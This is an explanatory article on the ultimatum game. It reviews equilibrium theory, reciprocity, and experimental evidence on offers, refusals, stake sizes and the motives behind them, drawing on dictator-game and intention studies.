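# The ultimatum game: fair division, refusal of unfair offers, and reputation

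## The game, its textbook solution and reciprocal altruism

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game for two people. One, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and otherwise neither gets anything. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and evolutionary theorists use the game to study what people regard as a fair division, how much they will give up rather than accept an unfair one, and how a person's reputation changes the offers others make.

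The economist John Harsanyi discussed games of this kind in 1961. In *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, Güth and Kocher (2013) describe how the experiments began. In September 1977 Werner Güth, a newly appointed economics professor in Cologne, left a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists with 1,000 German marks to run experiments. Psychologists had already found that people shared rewards fairly when one person decided the allocation. Güth wanted to know whether people would still share fairly in the simplest bargaining situation he could think of, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He published the results in 1982 with two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze.

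### The rules and the money-maximiser's solution

Suppose the sum of money, or pie, is 10 units, which the players can divide only in whole units. The proposer offers the responder some number of units from 0 to 10 and keeps the rest. Offers are usually stated as the responder's share, so 3 units out of 10 is an offer of 30%. The split does not change the size of the pie, so money is lost only when the responder refuses.

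The textbook solution comes from backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. A responder who cares only about money will accept an offer of 3, because the alternative is nothing, and will accept an offer of 1 for the same reason. A proposer who also cares only about money and expects this has no reason to offer more than 1, because a larger offer would only reduce the proposer's share.

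A responder offered zero is indifferent between accepting and refusing, since either way they get nothing. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in an online economics handbook, covers both responses. If the responder would accept zero, the proposer keeps all 10, and otherwise the proposer offers the smallest positive amount. The difference hardly matters when the units are small. If a dollar is divided in whole cents, the responder gets at most one cent.

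Game theorists call this solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player does the best they can at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. It assumes that both players want only their own money and that the proposer expects the responder to take any positive amount. In experiments, people depart from this solution. A generous offer may violate only the second assumption, because a perfectly selfish proposer can be afraid of refusal. Selfishness cannot so easily explain why a responder turns down 2 units and gets nothing, so Güth and Kocher regard refusals as the bigger problem for the assumption of pure self-interest.

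### Why an equal split is also an equilibrium

Nash equilibrium is an older and weaker standard than subgame perfection. It requires only that neither player could earn more by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays the same. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below 5, and the proposer offers 5. A lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, and a higher one would leave the proposer with less. The responder gets 5 and would not earn more by being willing to accept less, because the proposer is already offering 5. So the equal split is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any minimum acceptable offer (the smallest share the responder will take), as long as the proposer offers exactly that amount. Güth and Kocher note that every possible division of the pie can come about in this way.

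*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) simplifies the game to two possible offers. In its "Ultimatum Minigame", the proposer divides 4 units by making either a fair offer of 2, which the responder accepts automatically, or a low offer of 1, which the responder may accept or refuse. Each cell below lists the proposer's earnings first.

| | Responder accepts a low offer | Responder refuses a low offer |
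|---|---|---|
| Proposer makes the fair offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Proposer makes the low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the responder accepts low offers with probability *p*, a low offer earns the proposer 3*p* on average, against a certain 2 from the fair offer. The fair offer is therefore the proposer's best reply whenever *p* is at most two-thirds, which means the responder needs to refuse only a third of low offers. With a 10-unit pie, the responder has to refuse lower offers more often to deter them. Refusing an offer of 4 one time in six makes it no better for the proposer than an offer of 5, and deterring an offer of 2 requires refusing it at least 37.5% of the time.

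This equilibrium depends on a threat that a responder who wants only money would not carry out. Once a low offer is made, the responder in the minigame chooses between 1 and 0, with no later round in which refusing could bring a gain. That responder will accept, and a proposer who knows this will not believe the threat. Subgame perfection rules out such empty threats, leaving only the low offer and its acceptance. Responders could make the threat believable by binding themselves in advance or by already being known to refuse low offers, which economists call commitment. Each refusal loses the responder money, but being known for refusing can bring better offers.

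Some researchers dispute the subgame-perfect prediction even for a one-shot game, which is played once between people who will not meet again. Gale and colleagues argue that people mostly reach an equilibrium by trial and error, not by reasoning backwards from the end. A habit of refusing low offers costs money only when a low offer arrives. Once most proposers have learned not to make low offers, the habit costs next to nothing, so there is little pressure to lose it.

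Gale and colleagues tested this numerically with a pie of 40 and two simulated populations, in which every offer and every minimum acceptable offer was equally common at the start. Strategies that earned more became more common. The proposers settled on an offer of 9, or 22.5% of the pie, whereas the subgame-perfect offer would be 1. When they added errors to both populations at the same low, constant rate, the usual offer was 7. When proposers erred ten times as often as responders, it dropped to 2 or 3.

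The result also depends on what confused responders do. In the minigame, if a successful low offer earns the proposer 5 instead of 3, responders who refuse half the time no longer deter it, and learning leads to the low offer. The calculations are good reason to think that learning can lead somewhere other than the textbook solution. They explain equal splits much less well, since even the favourable runs end with offers of less than a quarter of the pie.

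### What "non-cooperative" means here

The ultimatum game belongs to non-cooperative game theory, in which each player chooses separately and nobody enforces a promise unless the rules provide for it. The rules of the ultimatum game require the experimenter to enforce a split that the responder has accepted, but nobody holds responders to an announcement that they will reject anything under half. In cooperative game theory, theorists assume that players can make binding agreements and ask which agreement would be reasonable, without modelling the bargaining. This was still the dominant approach when Güth started. He was interested in whether games with explicit moves could produce fair and efficient outcomes.

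A non-cooperative game can thus help researchers study cooperation and fair division. They often use the ultimatum game alongside the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by exploiting the other but both do worse if both try it. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may want to raise the pair's total earnings. But refusing an offer in the ultimatum game reduces the total to zero, so a concern for efficiency cannot explain it, as Güth and Kocher point out.

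### Reciprocal altruism and the chance of meeting again

Much real bargaining takes place between people who expect to deal with each other again, and a theory from biology suggests why that matters. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual, even though this initially leaves the helper worse off, if the other individual later returns the help and selection works against cheats who take help and give none. Trivers applied the idea to cleaning symbioses, in which one species removes parasites from another, to warning cries in birds, and to human beings, whose emotional responses to helpers and cheats he saw as part of the system that regulates the exchange.

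Reciprocal altruism requires the same individuals to meet repeatedly, so that help can be repaid. They must also recognise each other, or have some other way of directing help to those who gave it, because otherwise cheats would receive as much help as helpers do. Finally, the receiver must gain more from the help than the giver loses by giving it, so that both are better off once each has helped the other.

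In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton worked out how likely two players must be to meet again for cooperation to last. They studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a simple version is enough to derive the condition. In each round, each player decides whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, and after each round there is a probability *w* that the two will meet again. One strategy, tit for tat, is to help in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move.

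Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. Each gains *b* − *c* per round over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. A player who never helps takes *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and gets nothing afterwards. Never helping is therefore no better than tit for tat as long as (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is at least *b*, which simplifies to

*w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the helper loses 2 and the other player gains 5 each time, the chance of another meeting must be at least 2/5, or 40%, for tit-for-tat to do as well as cheating. At 60%, the pair plays 2.5 rounds on average and each tit-for-tat player earns 7.5, while a cheat would get 5. At 30%, mutual help earns only about 4.3, less than the cheat's 5.

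A population of tit-for-tat players can resist cheats when this condition holds. The condition does not explain how such a population gets started, because a lone helper loses 2 in the first round and gets nothing back where nobody else helps. Tit for tat is also vulnerable to mistakes, since one accidental failure to help can set off a long run of retaliation.

This reasoning does not carry over easily to the ultimatum game. Giving the responder one more unit of a fixed pie costs the proposer one unit, so *b* equals *c*, and the condition fails whenever another meeting is less than certain. Two people who take turns as proposer each earn 10 over two rounds, whether they split equally or the proposer takes everything each time. Returned generosity therefore produces no joint gain unless a unit is worth more to the person who currently has less.

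Repetition changes the value of refusing. A responder who turns down 1 unit today loses 1, but if this persuades the proposer to offer 5 from then on, the responder receives 4 more in every later round. A reputation for refusing low offers helps the responder by making a generous offer the proposer's best reply. A reputation for generosity does little for a proposer whose responder would accept anything and has no one else to deal with, but it can be valuable when people are free to choose their partners.

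### Indirect and strong reciprocity

Help can also be returned by someone other than the person who received it, through indirect reciprocity, in which third parties treat people well or badly because of how they were seen to treat others. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), people respond to their own experience of someone in direct reciprocity and to that person's reputation in indirect reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity can make helping worthwhile even between people who are unlikely to meet again.

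It also requires a rule for turning observed acts into reputations. Under "image scoring", the simplest such rule, a person's score depends only on whether they helped last time, whoever the recipient was, so someone who sensibly refuses to help a cheat looks like a cheat too. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

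Strong reciprocity differs from reciprocal altruism and indirect reciprocity because it needs no expected return. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, define a strong reciprocator as someone who will give up resources to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment, even when they gain nothing from it now or later. They illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma that two anonymous players play once, one after the other. If both cooperate, each earns 5. If both defect, each earns 2. If one cooperates and the other defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator nothing. Suppose the first player has cooperated. A reciprocal altruist moving second defects and takes the 7 because there will be no next round, and someone motivated by indirect reciprocity does the same because nobody is watching. A strong reciprocator cooperates, giving up 2 units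 to repay the first player. If the first player has defected, all three types defect.

By the same reasoning, a reciprocal altruist accepts 1 unit out of 10 in an anonymous one-shot ultimatum game. A strong reciprocator may refuse it. Fehr and Henrich count such refusals as strong negative reciprocity, a term that describes the behavior without explaining the motive. They acknowledge that the comparison also assumes players can understand what a one-shot game is. A person who half-consciously treats every encounter as the start of a relationship would also refuse, and their behavior would look the same as a strong reciprocator's.

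### How researchers run the experiments

Much of the laboratory procedure is meant to rule out such alternative explanations. Participants normally take home the money they earn, so refusing an offer costs them money. They also play anonymously. Earlier bargaining experiments often put people face to face and let them talk. Güth and Kocher write that Güth avoided this to keep out the effects of physical attraction, signalling, guesses about who could be trusted, and existing acquaintance. Fehr and Henrich add that when players know each other, one can always suspect that they will settle accounts after the session. In several experiments, even the experimenters could not see individual choices, only the overall results.

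Many sessions run for several rounds, so it matters who plays whom. Under stranger matching, participants face a new opponent each round, so they gain experience of the game but cannot build a reputation with anyone. In looser versions, a computer re-pairs people at random, and two of them may meet again without knowing it. Under partner matching, the same two people play every round. Comparing the two methods separates the effect of expecting to play the same person again from the effect of practice. Fehr and Henrich describe an experiment by Simon Gächter and Armin Falk that made this comparison using a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In one condition each first mover met ten different second movers, and in the other the same pair played ten rounds. Second movers cooperated much more in the fixed pairs.

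Researchers must also choose how to ask responders for their decisions. They can show each responder one offer, but this produces few observations of very low offers if few proposers make them. Under the strategy method, researchers ask responders in advance which offers they would accept, then apply the answer to the offer the proposer actually made. A shortcut is to ask only for the minimum acceptable offer, which assumes that anyone who accepts 3 would also accept every higher offer. This is true of most people, but Güth and Kocher report that a small number of responders refuse offers of more than half.

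The strategy method also changes the game slightly. The responder decides before seeing the offer, as if both players moved at the same time, so there is no later point at which a threat to refuse could turn out to be empty. Subgame perfection therefore rules out no Nash equilibria. The argument for accepting every positive offer must instead be that a plan to refuse some of them can never earn the responder more money and will sometimes earn less.

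## What people offer and refuse in one-shot laboratory games

### The first experiment

In *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had 21 pairs of people who had never played the game divide pies of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk gives the results in his lecture slides *Bargaining experiments*. The mean offer was 37% of the pie. Seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, the most common choice, and all of them offered more than one mark.

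When the subjects played again a week later, the proposers asked for more. The mean offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and one offered a mark or less. Responders refused five of the 21 offers. Falk's slides also put refusals at 19% of the 42 games in the two sessions, which comes to eight, so three would be from the first week. A rise from three to five could easily be chance in groups this small. Still, a week's experience had not taught responders to accept any offer they were given. Güth and Kocher remark that participants who reason backwards from the end of the game usually fail to reach an agreement, because they do not realise that the other person may find the result unacceptable.

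### Typical offers and refusal rates

Most later experiments produced somewhat higher offers. Güth and Kocher report that offers usually average 40–50% of the pie and that an equal split is still the most common offer. Falk's slides also combine 875 offers from several experiments, of which 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50%, and fewer than 4% gave less than about a fifth. More than half of the 875 offers come from a single Slovak experiment, but 70% of the offers in the other studies were also between 40% and 50%.

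A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found an average offer of 40% and a refusal rate of 16%. An overall refusal rate is hard to interpret because it depends on what proposers offered. If they all offer half, hardly any responders will refuse, even if many would have turned down less. To learn what responders will accept, one needs the refusal rate for each size of offer.

Slonim and Roth ran an ultimatum game experiment in Slovakia in 1994 and reported it in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (1998). Each of 82 proposers made ten offers, each to a different anonymous responder. Depending on the session, the sum to be divided was 60, 300 or 1,500 Slovak crowns, roughly 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. The table shows how many offers responders refused.

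| Offer | 60-crown pie | 300-crown pie | 1,500-crown pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half or more | 1 of 84 (1%) | 2 of 93 (2%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |
| 45–49.5% | 5 of 52 (10%) | 4 of 75 (5%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| 40–44.5% | 14 of 59 (24%) | 9 of 72 (13%) | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| 35–39.5% | 11 of 27 (41%) | 3 of 31 (10%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| Below 35% | 10 of 18 (56%) | 22 of 59 (37%) | 17 of 46 (37%) |

Across all three pies, responders refused 1.5% of offers of half or more, 6% of offers just below half, 13% of those between 40% and 44.5%, 20% of those between 35% and 39.5%, and 40% of lower offers. The same people appear up to ten times in these counts, so the 820 offers carry less information than offers from 820 separate pairs would. But Slonim and Roth found no systematic change in refusals from round to round, so combining the rounds does not hide a trend.

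Responders accept equal splits more often and more quickly than offers slightly below half. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) had enough data to show this in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade from 2,000 classroom experiments*, which used around 20,000 observations from standardised trading and bargaining games. Their results were broadly consistent across countries.

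Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. Estimates for such low offers are based on few cases. In the 60-crown sessions, for example, Slonim and Roth saw just one offer below 25%.

Refusal rates also depend on the experiment's design, so a rate from one kind of experiment is not a safe benchmark for another. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which players divided a loss of money, time or physical well-being, found that responders demanded more when researchers used the strategy method. Responders also demanded more when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain.

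### The offer that earns the proposer most

With refusal rates by size of offer, one can work out what a proposer who cares only about money should do. If the proposer offers a share *s* and responders accept that share with probability *A*(*s*), the proposer earns on average

(1 − *s*) × *A*(*s*).

Slonim and Roth used the offers below half the pie to fit a curve for an average responder's chance of refusing. With a pie of 60 crowns, the estimated chance is 9.4% for an offer of 45% and 77.8% for an offer of 25%. The next table uses the same curve to calculate acceptance rates for other offers, including the equal split, which is outside the fitted range. Earnings are a percentage of the pie.

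| Offer | Chance of acceptance, 60 crowns | Proposer's average earnings | Chance of acceptance, 1,500 crowns | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.8 | 12% | 11.2 |
| 20% | 11% | 8.5 | 45% | 36.2 |
| 30% | 41% | 28.5 | 83% | 57.9 |
| 40% | 80% | 48.0 | 97% | 57.9 |
| 45% | 91% | 49.8 | 99% | 54.2 |
| 50% | 96% | 47.9 | 99% | 49.7 |

With the small pie, a proposer who offered 20% would keep 80% if the responder accepted, but about nine times in ten the responder would refuse and the proposer would get nothing. Offering 45% earns the proposer nearly six times as much on average.

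The best offer is near 45% because acceptance rises quickly up to that point and more slowly after it. Raising the offer from 40% to 45% cuts the proposer's share from 60 to 55, a loss of 8%, but raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 91%, a gain of 13%. Raising it another five points cuts the proposer's share by 9% and raises the chance of acceptance by only about 6%. In general, the proposer's expected earnings increase with the offer until the proportional gain in acceptance equals the proportional loss of share, which happens where *A*′(*s*)/*A*(*s*) = 1/(1 − *s*), with *A*(*s*) the chance that an offer of share *s* is accepted.

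The curve slightly underestimates what an equal split earns. Responders refused only one of the 84 offers of half or more at this stake. At that rate, an equal split earns the proposer an average of 49.4% of the stake, about as much as an offer of 45%. This agrees with Güth and Kocher, who place the most profitable offer either at about 40% or at the equal split.

A proposer loses much more by offering too little than by offering too much. Someone who offers 50% when 45% would have been best loses at most two points, while someone who offers 30% loses 21. A proposer who is unsure how a stranger will respond therefore has good reason to err on the generous side, especially if they dislike risk. In the first round with the 60-crown pie, offers averaged 45%, almost exactly the calculated best offer.

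An offer close to half is weak evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused may make the same offer. To tell the two apart, researchers have to take away the responder's right to refuse.

### Do larger stakes stop the refusals?

The refusals may not mean much, because the sums are small. Turning down 20% of a $10 pie costs $2, which is a cheap way to express annoyance, but few people would give up 20% of a year's income for the same satisfaction. The economist Lester Telser argued from the law of demand that people should refuse unfair shares less often as the pie grows, because refusing costs them more. But Slonim and Roth point out that the satisfaction of punishing a low offer might also grow with the pie, in which case the refusal rate could stay the same.

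Early experiments seemed to show that the stakes made no difference. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) compared pies of $10 and $100. When the proposer was chosen at random, responders refused 3 of 24 offers at the lower stake and 5 of 27 at the higher one, according to Slonim and Roth. Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005) also raised the pie from $10 to $100 and found no statistically significant effect on behavior.

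Slonim and Roth were the first to detect a fall in refusals as the pie grew. Responders turned down 25.6% of all offers below half with the 60-crown pie, 16.0% with the 300-crown pie and 13.6% with the 1,500-crown pie. Even so, three responders in the 1,500-crown sessions each turned down one offer of 40%, giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages. Responders in those sessions also refused nine of the 16 offers between 20% and 24.5%.

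Cameron used larger stakes in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), a study of students at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia. Everyone first played for 5,000 rupiah, about $2.50. In the second round, against a new opponent, one group played for 5,000 again, another for 40,000 and a third for 200,000. The largest sum was about three times what the average participant spent in a month. By comparing the other groups with the one that stayed at 5,000, Cameron could separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of having already played once.

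| Second-round pie | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 29 | 39.9% | 69.2% |
| 40,000 rupiah | 35 | 44.8% | 91.2% |
| 200,000 rupiah | 37 | 41.9% | 89.7% |

Cameron estimated that a responder was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share of 200,000 rupiah than the same share of 5,000. The evidence is fairly thin, because the difference only just passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.045) and a joint test found no significant difference among the three groups. Cameron's 1995 working paper had concluded that responders were just as willing to refuse a given share at high stakes. The published article concluded, more cautiously, that they become more willing to accept.

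One student playing for a share of 200,000 rupiah refused an offer of 41,000, about a month's spending for such a student. Cameron also asked a fourth group to play for imaginary money. In the first round, they were about 26 percentage points more likely to refuse a given share than people playing for real money. So the cost of refusing does affect responders, but some will still give up a large sum.

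### Why the mix of offers matters

Experiments on stakes disagree partly because most proposers offer close to half, and responders rarely refuse such offers even when the stakes are small. On Slonim and Roth's curve, the chance of refusing a 45% offer drops from 9.4% with the smallest pie to 1.5% with the largest, or about eight percentage points. The chance of refusing a 25% offer drops from 77.8% to 33.4%, or 44 points. Nearly everyone refuses a 5% offer at either stake. The effect of stakes is therefore easiest to see in offers of around 25%, but more than three-quarters of proposers' actual offers were at least 40%.

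A small experiment is likely to miss a real effect of stakes on refusals. Slonim and Roth checked this by generating 500 artificial datasets in which higher stakes reduced refusals as their curve predicted. When they used only the first round, with about as many responders as the earlier studies had, they detected the effect less than one time in twenty at the usual 5% significance level. With all ten rounds, they detected the difference between the smallest and largest stakes every time. The $10 and $100 experiments would therefore probably have found no significant effect whether or not the stakes mattered.

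The mix of offers can also change with the stakes, which distorts a simple comparison of refusal rates. In the Slovak experiment, only one of the 156 offers below half was lower than 25% when the pie was 60 crowns, compared with 20 of 155 when it was 1,500 crowns. Because responders with the most money at stake received more of these very low offers, their overall refusal rate of 13.6% makes them look less tolerant than they were.

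The 1,500-crown group refused none of the offers between 45% and 49.5% or between 35% and 39.5%, and 5% of those between 40% and 44.5%. Among lower offers, it refused 2 of 18 between 30% and 34.5%, 3 of 8 between 25% and 29.5%, and 12 of 20 below 25%. At these rates, it would have refused about seven of the 60-crown group's 156 offers, or 4.5%. The raw refusal rate was about half as high when the stakes were 25 times larger, but on comparable offers the estimated drop was more than four-fifths. This estimate is rough because some of the ranges contain very few offers.

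In Cameron's experiment the distortion was in the opposite direction. Among proposers who moved up to the 200,000-rupiah pie, the number offering less than 20% fell from nine to three. Some of the rise in acceptance therefore came from better offers, and the raw rates exaggerate how much more tolerant the responders became.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed their experiment to produce frequent low offers, because a stakes effect should be easiest to see there. They ran it in northeast India with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 200 days' wages. They found that responders were less likely to refuse the same share of a larger sum, and that refusals approached zero as the stakes rose. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog post about the study, responders refused only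 one of 24 offers at 20,000 rupees, compared with more than a quarter at 2,000.

This is the strongest evidence that enough money will make nearly everyone accept, but it depends on 24 decisions, and a true refusal rate of up to about 20% could plausibly produce a single refusal in a sample that size. People also refused many offers when the pie was 2,000 rupees, which was about 20 days' wages and far more than is normally at stake in a laboratory. Refusing does become rarer as it becomes more expensive, which supports part of the objection about small stakes. But small stakes don't fully explain the ordinary laboratory results, because many responders also turn down sums they would notice losing.

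If responders accept smaller shares as the pie grows, selfish proposers should offer less. On Slonim and Roth's curve, the most profitable offer drops from about 45% of a 60-crown pie to about 35% of a 1,500-crown pie. Inexperienced proposers' first offers barely changed, averaging 45% at the lowest stake and 42% at the highest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Offers in the higher-stakes sessions did decline as proposers gained experience.

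Larney, Rotella and Barclay's *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (2019) combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers at different real-money stakes. The average difference in offers between low and high stakes was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14), so any general effect is likely to be small. Studies with a bigger gap between their lowest and highest stakes did not find noticeably larger effects. The analysis covers only offers, so it does not conflict with the fall in refusals at higher stakes found by Slonim and Roth and by Andersen and colleagues.

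Individual studies are much less conclusive. Carpenter and colleagues' experiment had 39 participants in the ultimatum game. Larney and colleagues calculated that offers in it were 0.36 standard deviations lower at the higher stake, but the confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 1.00, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Andersen and colleagues did report that proposers offered smaller shares when the stake was larger.

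Fear of losing a large sum may explain why proposers do not usually take more advantage of responders who would accept less. Cameron suggests that proposers can become more risk-averse as the pie grows. A responder knows exactly what refusing an offer will cost, but the proposer has to guess which offers the responder will accept. With three months' spending money at stake, the proposer may prefer to give up a few more percentage points for a better chance of getting anything at all.

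## Experiments that change one rule to find the motive

The ordinary ultimatum game cannot show whether a proposer is motivated by fairness or by fear of refusal, or why a responder refuses an offer. A responder who turns down 20% may dislike getting less than the proposer, want to punish greed, or be too angry to care about the money. Researchers try to separate these motives by changing one rule and checking whether people still behave the same way.

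### Offers when nobody can refuse

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, took away the responder's right to refuse. In the resulting dictator game, the first player divides the money and the other player has to accept the division. Someone who offers half in the ultimatum game only for fear of refusal should give nothing as a dictator, while someone who offers half out of fairness should still give half.

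Cooper and Kagel (2013) report in their survey of such experiments, *Other-Regarding Preferences*, that the most common offer fell from half the pie to zero. But many dictators still gave something. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving* that 79% did so in the sessions with a $10 pie, where the most common gift was $3 rather than zero and 20% gave half. Forsythe and colleagues found no significant difference between their $5 and $10 games, so the most common gift is probably too unstable to be a good summary. On average, dictators gave roughly a fifth of the money, compared with the 40–50% that proposers usually offer.

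By simple subtraction, about 20 percentage points of a typical offer would remain without the threat of refusal, and the threat accounts for the other 20 to 30. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 129 papers, the average gift in the dictator game was 28%, so fear of refusal would account for somewhat less of the offer. In these experiments, 36% of dictators kept everything and 17% gave half. If proposers are like dictators, some make offers only because they fear refusal, while others would offer just as much without that fear.

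A better test has the same people play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018) did this with 121 Japanese students in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*. The students offered 13 percentage points more as proposers than as dictators. The students then played another ultimatum game in which a lottery replaced half of the offers, and responders could not tell which ones. Responders lowered their minimum acceptable offers by about 8 points, and proposers lowered their offers by about 5.

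A selfish proposer would offer less here because responders are more forgiving. But the students' expectations about refusals did not account for the drop in offers. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the drop reflected proposers' preferences as well as their strategy. Perhaps some students were less generous because nobody could be sure that a low offer came from them. However, everyone played the games in the same order, so offers may also have fallen with practice.

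Cooper and Kagel describe a 1996 experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser that shows how flexible proposers' fairness can be. The players divided 100 chips, each worth three times as much money to the proposer as to the responder, and only the proposer knew this. An even split of the chips looked fair to the responder but gave the proposer three-quarters of the money. Proposers offered slightly less than half the chips, and responders refused just 8% of the offers.

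When the chips were worth three times as much to the responder instead, proposers offered an average of 31 chips. This was closer to an equal split of the money, which would have taken 25 chips, than to an equal split of the chips. Responders, who could not see why they were getting so few, refused 21% of the offers. In both versions, proposers tended to favour whichever idea of fairness paid them more.

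### How far dictator giving measures kindness

One problem with subtracting dictators' gifts from proposers' offers is that the gifts vary with the procedure. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had dictators divide $10 using envelopes, so that even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. Two-thirds gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. The researchers concluded that giving depends heavily on what others will know.

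Bolton and colleagues tested this explanation and found no support for it. In their own $10 game, about 56% of dictators gave nothing even though the experimenter could see each choice, and concealing the choices did not reduce giving. They suspect that the wording of the instructions explains more of the difference between experiments.

Whether dictators give also depends on what else they can do with the money. In a 2007 experiment by John List, which Cooper and Kagel describe, 71% of dictators gave something when they could only give or keep money, but only 10% did when they could also take up to $5 from the other person. This is hard to explain if dictators simply want the other person to have more, because someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing has no obvious reason to change their mind when they could also take $5.

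Some dictators will pay to avoid the decision. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked people to divide $10, then gave them the chance to leave with $9 without the other person ever hearing about the game. Eleven of 40 took the $9. They could have kept $9 and given the other person $1, so concern about the two payoffs cannot explain their choice. In a version where recipients would not know where any money had come from, only one of 24 dictators left.

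Dana, Weber and Kuang found that some people also avoid learning how their choices affect others. When dictators could see both payoffs, 14 of 19 gave up $1 so that each person would get $5. Other dictators had to click a button to see the other person's payoffs. Clicking cost nothing, but 14 of 32 didn't click, and 12 of those 14 chose the option that paid them more.

Dictators therefore give partly to look fair, to others or to themselves. The 20 to 28 points they still give without a threat of refusal probably overstate how much people care about a stranger's earnings. The rest of an ultimatum offer isn't necessarily due to fear of refusal, because the proposer may want to look fair too.

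### Who made the low offer

In a 1995 experiment, Sally Blount studied responders' motives by varying who chose the split. Cooper and Kagel describe three conditions, in which the offer came from the proposer, from a third person with no stake in it, or from a computer that drew it at random. Participants stated their minimum acceptable offers in advance, and in every condition a refusal left both players with nothing.

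Responders care about who chose the two amounts, as well as the amounts themselves. They were willing to accept significantly less when a computer drew the offer than when the proposer chose it. Inaba and colleagues found the same with a lottery, which lowered their students' minimum acceptable offers by an average of 10 percentage points.

In Blount's third-party condition, the offer was chosen by a third person who gained nothing from making it low, and a refusal would hurt a proposer who had not chosen it. Responders' minimum acceptable offers were still not significantly different from those in the ordinary game. This result doesn't quite fit the explanation that responders refuse low offers to punish greedy proposers. Perhaps responders object to anyone deciding that they should get less, or perhaps the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

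The answers also depended on how Blount asked. At first, participants stated their minimum before they knew which role they would have. When Blount told people they would be responders and showed them the distribution from which offers would come, the share who would accept $1 or less from a proposer with a stake in the split rose from just under 35% to over 60%. Responders still accepted lower offers from the computer than from a person.

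### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) left the decision with the proposer but limited the options. One option was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder (8/2). In three games the alternative was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, and in a fourth there was no alternative.

Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated these games with 50 students. A computer made the offers, but the students believed that other students were making them. Güney and Newell told another 45 students that a coin flip would decide between the two splits. The table shows how many responders refused the 8/2 split.

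| Alternative to 8/2 | Falk and colleagues, proposer chooses | Güney and Newell, proposer chooses | Güney and Newell, coin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 26.7% | 42% | 33% |
| None | 18% | 14% | 22% |
| 10/0 | 8.9% | 18% | 15% |

In Falk and colleagues' experiment, 18% of responders refused an unequal offer even when the proposer had no alternative and so had done nothing that deserved punishment. In *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) take this as evidence that some people dislike unequal outcomes however they come about.

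When the proposer could have offered 5/5 instead, refusals of 8/2 rose by 26 percentage points to 44.4%. The responder was still choosing between 2 and nothing, so the increase must be a reaction to the proposer passing over the equal split. When the alternative was 10/0, 8/2 was the kinder choice, and only 8.9% of responders refused it. Dislike of the outcome alone would therefore explain less than half of the refusals in the 5/5 game.

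The difference between a proposer having no alternative and having only a worse one is less certain. Güney and Newell found that responders refused 8/2 slightly more often when the alternative was 10/0 than when there was none, and they report that Matthias Sutter found a refusal rate of almost 28% with the 10/0 alternative in a 2007 experiment. In all of these experiments, responders refused 8/2 most often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5.

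The coin results suggest that part of this effect has nothing to do with intentions. When the coin decided, refusals in the 5/5 game fell from 60% to 37%, as one would expect if responders care about intentions. But refusals were still 22 percentage points higher with 5/5 as the alternative than with 10/0, compared with 42 points when responders thought a person had chosen. Roughly half of the original gap may therefore come from responders comparing the offer with what they might have had. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and made up of different people.

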